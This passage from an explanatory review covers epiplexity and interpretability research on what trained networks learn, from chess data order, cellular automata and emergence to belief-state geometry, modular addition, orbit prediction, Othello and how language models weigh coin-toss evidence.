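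They then tested the effect of data order using chess games from the website Lichess. One version of the data gave the moves and then the final position, and the other gave the position first. Working out the final position from the moves only requires tracking the pieces, while predicting the moves from the position requires inferring how the game could have reached it. With networks of up to 160 million weights, the position-first version had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. At small computing budgets the difference disappeared, perhaps because the networks learned only surface patterns common to both versions.

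The networks therefore predicted the position-first data less accurately but learned more from them. The final loss can't show how much they learned, because it measures only what they still can't predict.

Finzi and colleagues next trained both kinds of network further on two new tasks. The networks did about equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the position-first network was significantly better at judging which side was ahead, and by how much. This fits the idea that it had learned more about positions. But familiarity with the format could explain part of the advantage, because the judging task also presented the position first and then the answer, while the puzzles consisted of moves.

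### Structure that the source does not contain

Hiding part of the input can force a network to learn something the generating program never does. In one experiment, a network had to predict four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells without seeing the first few cells of the starting row. Its loss settled at one bit per hidden cell, the lowest possible. The computing needed to reach that level grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if the network were testing every possible starting row and ruling out those that conflicted with the cells it had seen so far. The measured epiplexity grew too, although the generating program only applied the rule and left out a few cells.

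An easier version used random sequences built from eight symbols, in which each symbol's probabilities depended on the one before. Every sequence had new probabilities, and the network received them for some of the symbols. It had to use those and estimate the rest from the sequence so far, although the program that generated the sequences doesn't estimate any. The network's final loss matched the loss a predictor could achieve by doing both. Epiplexity was higher than when the network received all the probabilities or none, because in those cases it needed only one of the two methods.

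The same thing can happen without hidden information in Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid where each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The rule doesn't define any objects, but some patterns persist and move. A glider, for example, is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps.

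Suppose an otherwise empty grid of a million cells contains one glider, and we want to know where it will be after 400 steps. Applying the rule to every cell takes 400 million updates. Someone who knows about gliders can just move it 100 cells along the diagonal. If there are many objects, they also need to know how to recognise each kind, how fast it moves and what happens in collisions. These facts take much longer to write down than the rule, but they save a lot of computing. So for a learner that can't run the full simulation, the best model may be longer than the program that produced the data.

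Finzi and colleagues use this to define emergence. They call a system emergent if a faster and a slower learner need about equally complex models for one step, but over many steps the slower learner needs a more complex model than the faster one, and the gap grows with the size of the system. They haven't proved that the Game of Life meets this definition.

Their experimental evidence comes from rule 54, which also has gliders. Some networks predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while others wrote out 16 rows along the way, four steps apart. At low budgets, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Above a certain budget, writing out the intermediate rows suddenly gave the shorter description, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the networks with enough computing power had learned the simple rule and applied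 it repeatedly, while the others learned about gliders and their collisions.

The drop is good evidence that a larger budget can favour a simpler model. The part about gliders is an inference from code lengths and known facts about rule 54, since the experiment did not look for gliders in the networks' hidden activity. Epiplexity is a model's length in bits, and many different models can have the same length.

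The same reasoning explains why AlphaZero needs a large network to judge positions. With unlimited computing power, a short program could play perfect chess by following every line of play to its end, but AlphaZero can't do that. Finzi and colleagues expect natural data to resemble chess at any realistic level of computing power. A simulation of the underlying physics might be a simpler model of the data, but it would take too much computation to run, so more computing power should usually reveal more structure.

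### Text and images

Finzi and colleagues used the teacher–student method to compare English web text, chess games and small greyscale images, with one token per character or pixel. Text had the most epiplexity and images had the least, even though the images contained the most information in total. Over 99% of the information in the images was random to the networks, mainly the exact brightness of each pixel.

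For larger datasets, they used published formulas for how loss falls with more weights and more data. If the part of the loss that depends on the number of training tokens D is (D₀/D)^β, the loss-curve estimate for a dataset of M tokens approaches

β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × M^(1−β)

as computing power grows without limit. Converted to bits, their constants give about 90 billion for a trillion tokens of text and 5 billion for a trillion tokens of images of 32 × 32 pixels. The 90 billion bits are only about 3% of the total description of the text.

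The comparison depends on how the data are encoded as tokens. A text token in these formulas usually covers several characters, while an image token is a single pixel value. When another network first converts images into codes for larger visual patterns, the estimate for a trillion tokens rises to about 14 billion bits. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the difference in epiplexity helps explain why training on text improves performance on so many other tasks. That may be part of the reason, but text also describes many of those tasks directly, and a count of bits would not measure that.

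### Transfer to new tasks

The hope behind epiplexity is that a model that has learned more structure will have more to reuse on other tasks. Finzi and colleagues emphasise that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task, because the structure may be irrelevant to it. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), a team that includes two of the original researchers, called the link to transfer "largely untested" and set out to test it in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

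Five language models were each trained on one of five sources, which included Wikipedia, computer code and medical papers. Epiplexity, estimated from the loss curves, correlated at 0.88 with the models' average scores on seven tests. This result is suggestive at best, because there are only five points (p = 0.05) and the sources differ in many ways besides epiplexity.

A more direct test used epiplexity to choose the training data. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither standard estimate gives a signal that takes little compute and that gradient descent could follow from batch to batch. Su and colleagues instead predicted how much each source would add to the loss-curve estimate and sampled more from those predicted to add the most. They compared their method, EpiSelect, with sampling in proportion to each source's size and with ADO, an earlier method that favours sources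 whose loss is falling quickly. The table gives average accuracy on ten tests.

| Selection method | 124 million weights | 1.3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 38.7% | 42.2% |
| ADO | 39.4% | 42.8% |
| EpiSelect | 39.5% | 43.3% |

Averaged over three runs, the gain over ADO is negligible for the smaller model and half a percentage point for the larger one. Su and colleagues also acknowledge that maximising their approximation of epiplexity may not maximise epiplexity itself.

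In one experiment, researchers rewarded a text generator for producing data that raised another model's estimated epiplexity. Training on this text raised that model's average score on a set of language tests from 73.9 to 76.7. But text from an unrewarded generator raised it to 76.0, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the reward.

Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, constructed two datasets in which the one with more total structure had less structure useful for the final task. Each sequence had a long background followed by a short clue, and the task depended only on the clue. Dataset A had richly patterned backgrounds but rarely contained a useful clue, while dataset B had simpler backgrounds and nearly always contained one. Li's measure of learned structure was higher for A in all three runs. Yet networks trained on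 B were more accurate on the task in two of them, by 25 and 47 percentage points, and 0.6 points less accurate in the other. When Li made useful clues equally common in both datasets, the measure was still higher for A by about as much, but the average difference in accuracy shrank to 0.6 points.

Li's measure was essentially the lowest loss a network reached, which is a poor substitute for epiplexity. Repetitive data can have a very low loss and very little epiplexity, and in the chess experiment the version with the higher loss had more epiplexity. Li's experiment therefore doesn't show that epiplexity would rank the two datasets wrongly. But the argument also applies to epiplexity, because a network can use any number of bits to encode background patterns without learning anything about the clue.

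## What has been found inside trained predictors

Epiplexity measures how much structure a network has learned, but doesn't identify it. To identify it, researchers have to look inside the network, and for sequences a general argument suggests what they should find. A perfect predictor must distinguish between two pasts that lead to different futures, because if it treated them alike from then on, it would get at least one of the futures wrong.

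### Beliefs about hidden states

The argument takes an exact form for a hidden Markov model. At each step, such a process emits a symbol and moves to a new hidden state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer who knows these probabilities but sees only the symbols can keep a belief η, which lists the probability of each hidden state. Let T_x be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process emits x and moves from state i to state j. After the symbol x, the new belief is

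η′ = ηT_x / (sum of the entries of ηT_x)

The entries of ηT_x add up to the probability that the next symbol is x, and the entries of ηT_xT_yT_z add up to the probability that the next three symbols are x, y and z. The belief η therefore determines the probability of every future sequence. If the hidden states contain no redundancy, different beliefs give different probabilities, so a perfect predictor has to distinguish between all the beliefs.

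Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* with a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each of the three stages a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first symbol is 1. The 1 stage is twice as likely to have emitted it as the random stage, which emits 1 only half the time, so the process is now at the random stage with probability 2/3 and at the 0 stage with probability 1/3. If a 0 follows, those two stages are equally likely to have emitted it, so the process is now equally likely to be at the 0 stage or the 1 stage.

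| Symbols seen | Belief in the 0, 1 and random stages | Chance that the next symbol is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

All three beliefs give the same odds for the next symbol, but they imply different futures.

The argument requires different beliefs to produce different internal states in the network, but it doesn't determine how the network arranges those states. It applies most directly to recurrent networks, because a transformer could recompute each belief from the earlier tokens when needed.

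### The geometry of beliefs

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict Mess3, a process with three hidden states. An ideal observer's belief about the hidden state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The researchers recorded the transformer's residual stream, the list of 64 numbers that the layers update for each token, and fitted a probe, a linear formula for estimating the ideal observer's belief from those numbers. The fractal appeared in the probe's output. It emerged gradually during training and remained when they fitted the probe on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the probe's outputs all fell near the centre of the triangle.

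Mess3 is a fairly easy test, because its beliefs closely match the odds for the next symbol, which the last layer has to produce anyway. A second process emits two random bits and then their exclusive or. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same odds for the next symbol. Distances between these beliefs matched distances in the network's representation with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-symbol odds. So the network kept distinctions that matter only for later symbols. The probe recovered this geometry from the activity of all the layers together, but not from the last layer alone. That fits the theory, because the last layer can drop any distinction that doesn't affect the next symbol.

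This result doesn't follow from either general claim, because a network that gave each belief an arbitrary pattern could approximate the ideal observer's probabilities and compress the data equally well.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on data from five hidden processes. Representing beliefs about each process takes two dimensions. At every step, the five outputs determined a single token out of 432, so nothing in the data marked the five parts. A representation of all the joint beliefs would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate representations need only 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity, whereas the joint representation would need 135. The five parts occupied nearly perpendicular directions. The main network was only 120 units wide, too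 narrow for the joint representation, but networks four times as wide gave similar results.

Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes beliefs about the five parts depend on each other, so that keeping them separate loses information. The networks' representations still shrank to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps and expanded only later, if the replacements were frequent enough to matter. They conclude that transformers are biased toward factored representations. The output step may contribute to this bias. When the parts are independent, a token's probability is the product of five probabilities, one for each part, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms that a linear readout can compute.

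### Beliefs in language models

Real text has no known list of hidden states, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added known ones. While a language model wrote ordinary text, Jerpelea nudged its activity along one of eight unrelated directions. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million weights on 400,000 of these documents, without giving it any information about the directions.

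A probe recovered the ideal observer's belief with an R² of 0.49. The probe picked the right direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer, which had access to the writing model. But a control network, trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the traces of each direction, which doesn't require knowledge of the ring.

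The arrangement of the eight states is better evidence. Jerpelea averaged the network's activity for each state, using only the text before the first switch so that leftover traces of a neighbouring state couldn't create a ring. Of the 2,520 possible orders of eight states around a ring, the true order fitted the averages best, while in the controls it ranked near the middle. The ring accounted for 38% of the variation among the averages, so it was one pattern among several.

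In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave an existing language model, the one-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions roughly matched the curve, and varying the curve's mean moved its activity along a smooth, bent path. In one test, the mean jumped from 300 to 700 after a thousand numbers. The model's predicted mean soon followed, but its predicted spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to settle again.

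A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) calls a distinction "rerouted" when it remains readable in the activity after further training but no longer affects decisions. Sarfati and colleagues tested whether a network used the information by changing its activity directly. Moving the activity in a straight line from the pattern for a mean of 300 towards the one for 700 produced predictions centred on 500 but spread far too widely. Moving it along the bent path kept the spread much closer to the right value, so the shape of the path affects the layers that read it.

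### Two ways to add on a circle

The best-known example of a network switching to a structured solution comes from modular addition (for example, 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12). Small networks trained with weight decay on part of the addition table often show grokking, the delayed generalisation that Sheppard and colleagues tried to speed up.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that such networks place the numbers on circles and add angles. On the 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles with the identities

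cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For 8 and 6, these give 0.5 and 0.87, the coordinates of 60°, which is 2 o'clock. To choose the answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, so a little noise could confuse them. A second circle, on which each step is 150°, gives those neighbours −0.87. When the two scores are added, the right answer's total is 2 and no other candidate's is more than 1.

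*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls this the Clock algorithm, and reports that very similar networks often learn a different one, the Pizza. The Pizza starts by averaging the two points on the circle, which attention can do easily. The average of 8 and 6 lies at 210°, and the average of 2 and 0 lies at 30°, on the opposite side of the centre. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its average on the line through these two points, and each other sum has its own line, so the network can identify the sum from the line the average is on. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, as 10 and 4 are, because their average is the centre of the circle, where all the lines cross. Networks often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention can switch it abruptly from one algorithm to the other.

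How different the algorithms are depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both algorithms carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact theorem, a few remainders identify a number; for example, 5 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4. In a Pizza network that added modulo 59, one group of units responded to numbers about four apart. Other groups have different spacings, and only the right answer gets strong support from all of them.

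The approximation theorem covers a memorised table as well as both circular methods. Both kinds of solution can also reach a training loss near zero, so the code length of the training answers hardly distinguishes them. The circular methods take fewer bits to describe, because a table of sums modulo 97 has 9,409 entries, while a circle needs only 97 points, which a short formula can generate.

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) measured this directly by compressing the networks, discarding unneeded detail in their weights. The compressed size rose while a network memorised and fell when it began to generalise. In networks trained without weight decay or any other regularisation, the size never fell and the networks never generalised. They may simply not have been trained for long enough, since the networks of Sheppard and colleagues usually did generalise without weight decay, though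 very slowly. The fall in size also doesn't prove that simplification caused generalisation, because the compressed size is only an upper limit on a network's complexity, and the penalties that encourage generalisation may also make weights easier to compress. Still, this is the clearest case in which a preference for short total descriptions predicted what researchers then found inside a network, although it did not predict whether they would find the Clock or the Pizza.

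### Compression as a shadow of understanding

Some researchers go further and equate compression with understanding. The philosophy paper *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) defends a more careful version, in which compression is the "representational shadow" of understanding and not the same thing. On this account, someone understands a domain if they have a mental model that captures the relations between its parts well enough to predict it. Whatever the model predicts does not have to be stored separately, so understanding makes compression possible.

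Their main example is astronomy. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets over decades. Johannes Kepler found that the planets move in ellipses, so a few numbers for each orbit could replace long tables of positions. Isaac Newton's law of gravity then explained the ellipses, and also covered moons, comets and tides. A stenographer could also shorten Brahe's records by abbreviating recurring words, but that would reveal nothing about the planets.

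Queloz and Beckmann don't think such cases refute them. They argue that even a zip program uses real patterns, but these are patterns in the notation. The same data can be compressed using very different structures, so we have to ask which one a compressor has captured. This position is sensible, but it gives up much of the compression claim's appeal, because a short code no longer shows that a model has captured the right structure.

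Queloz and Beckmann also offer a reason to expect trained networks to be hard to interpret. People want understanding that they can demonstrate to others and teach, which favours a few short principles. A network trained only to predict doesn't have to demonstrate or teach what it learns, so they expect it to develop "opaque understanding", which predicts well but has no simple form. Their signs of real understanding include success on unfamiliar problems and errors that follow a pattern.

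### Predicting orbits without the force law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict planetary orbits would go beyond describing them, as Kepler did, and learn the Newtonian mechanics that explains them. They simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around a star and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next positions. Its predictions were extremely accurate, with an R² above 0.9999.

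Newton's law gives the force between a star and a planet as proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict the force on the planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They then trained it on forces from about 10,000 simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of systems, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on the distance. When the predictions came from a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

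The network does badly by Queloz and Beckmann's criteria, since it fails on an unfamiliar problem and its errors follow no consistent law. But part of the test was harder than it looks, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so no predictor could work out the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by supplying two true forces for each test system. In the solar-system test they also rescaled the forces so that mass didn't matter, but the predictions were still poor.

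A small version of the experiment tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions and 10 force values per system and had to fill in the rest. Most results were poor, but the prompt didn't mention that the values were forces. All three models are now well behind the best ones.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so at the start of training, neighbouring positions were as unrelated as two random words. After training, the tokens' order along each axis was still only partly recoverable, with an R² of about 0.86. Liu and colleagues used plain coordinates instead, and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They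 varied how many past positions the network received as input on simple elliptical orbits.

| Positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The first network is called Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicted more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points averages out the noise.

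The result for the force is less impressive than it looks. Over a short time step, a planet's acceleration is nearly proportional to

next position − 2 × current position + previous position

A network that takes two positions and predicts the third has all three, so a linear probe can recover the force from them even if the network never uses a force law. The probe also doesn't test whether the network can apply the law to a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested. The finding about ellipses is harder to explain this way, because the shape of an orbit isn't a simple sum of a few positions.

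The approximation claim correctly implies that a network can learn to predict orbits, but it implies nothing about forces. The compression claim also gives no reason to expect Newton's law here, because when the data contain only ellipses, a few numbers per orbit describe them about as briefly as a force law with starting positions and speeds. Newton's law gives a shorter description once the same model also has to cover comets, tides and falling objects, but this network's training data included none of those.

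### Legal moves and whole boards

Othello is a board game in which players take turns placing pieces on an 8 × 8 board and capture lines of the opponent's pieces. Researchers have trained networks on nothing but lists of moves and found that probes could recover the board state from the networks' activity. In one case, the probes gave different results when researchers labelled pieces by colour than when they labelled them as belonging to the current player or the opponent.

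Vafa and colleagues again tested what carries over to new tasks, using a transformer trained on 20 million games. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the transformer further on 100 examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. Although the transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time, it scored 0.703 on a scale from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one. An identical transformer without the training on games scored 0.708.

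When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct the Othello board, the reconstructions were often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The networks also tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks recover enough of the board to find the legal moves. They cite a 2024 analysis that described an Othello network's internal computation as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many local rules instead of one coherent model of the game.

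Some of their own results are more favourable. Training on games raised the transformer's accuracy at judging which player had more pieces from 75.4% to 95.6%, which would be hard to explain if the transformer had learned little about the board. In Shai and colleagues' experiment with exclusive or, the network's earlier layers kept distinctions that were missing from the last one. The poor scores might have a similar cause. If further training mainly uses the last layer, it could miss information about the board that earlier layers contain.

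Local rules may also suit the architecture. The rules of Othello are short, but applying them move by move takes up to 60 sequential steps, and this transformer had only 12 layers. A long list of rules that can all run at once may be the best description it can use within that limit, as with the gliders in the Game of Life. In a simpler test, where a token moved along a line of five positions, a recurrent network that updates its state at every step scored 0.782 for treating equal positions alike, compared with 0.483 for a transformer. To predict the right mechanism for Othello, a measure of description length would also have to account for computing time, because length alone favours the short rules of the game.

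### Agents that succeed with a poor model

Some agents learn an explicit model of their surroundings, which predicts how their internal state will change after each action. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three leading designs on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. They had each model predict many steps ahead and compared the result with the internal state it computed from the actual observations. Agents trained for reward could solve a task even though their predictions went wrong after a few steps.

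In one of these designs, other parts of the network compensated for the poor predictions because they had learned which actions lead to reward. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed those parts and planned with the learned model alone, agents that saw the pole and cart through a camera did much worse, while agents whose models predicted well did about as well as before. Across 30 tasks, reward and prediction quality were essentially unrelated (rank correlation −0.11).

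They also showed how a probe can miss such a failure. A probe tests what a representation contains at one moment, but not whether the model correctly predicts what happens next. In a simulation, they represented the state of the cart and pole exactly and added noise only to the predictions of how it would change. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, while the agent's reward fell.

### The evidence behind a prediction

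The opening argument concerned whole futures, so a strict test of a belief is how it changes with new evidence. Li, Wu and colleagues ran this test on nine language models with 8 to 397 billion weights in *Same Answer, Different Future* (November 2026). The data were coin tosses, with every bias equally likely at first, so the ideal estimate of the chance of heads is the one from the prequential code, (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2). One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give 1/2. One more head raises the first estimate to 0.6 but the second to only 0.51, because the second is based on more tosses.

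To measure this weight, they gave a model some evidence, added m new tosses, and calculated how strongly its answer still depended on the old proportion of heads (a) and how strongly on the new one (S). The weight of the old evidence, in tosses, is

w = m × a / S

For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 64. These values are the same whether the observer saw the 64 tosses one by one or only read the totals.

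For the language models, it made a large difference whether the tosses were given as a list or a summary. The same 64 tosses counted as 20 to 53 tosses when listed and as 9 to 151 when summarized, depending on the model. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. In five of the six models that Li and colleagues could examine most closely, a list and a summary that had led to the same estimate led to different estimates after the same 16 new tosses. So these models distinguish between histories that an ideal predictor would treat as the same.

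Li and colleagues think the models store an answer but not the evidence for it, and reread the text to judge the evidence each time. In one test, they directly changed a model's activity to give it the answer that a list of tosses would have produced. In the two smallest models, 16 new tosses removed the change, but a neutral passage of the same length did not. When a model first reasoned in writing and wrote down the totals, 64 tosses carried the weight of 58 to 67 in either form. The answer then followed the written totals even when the model had miscounted.
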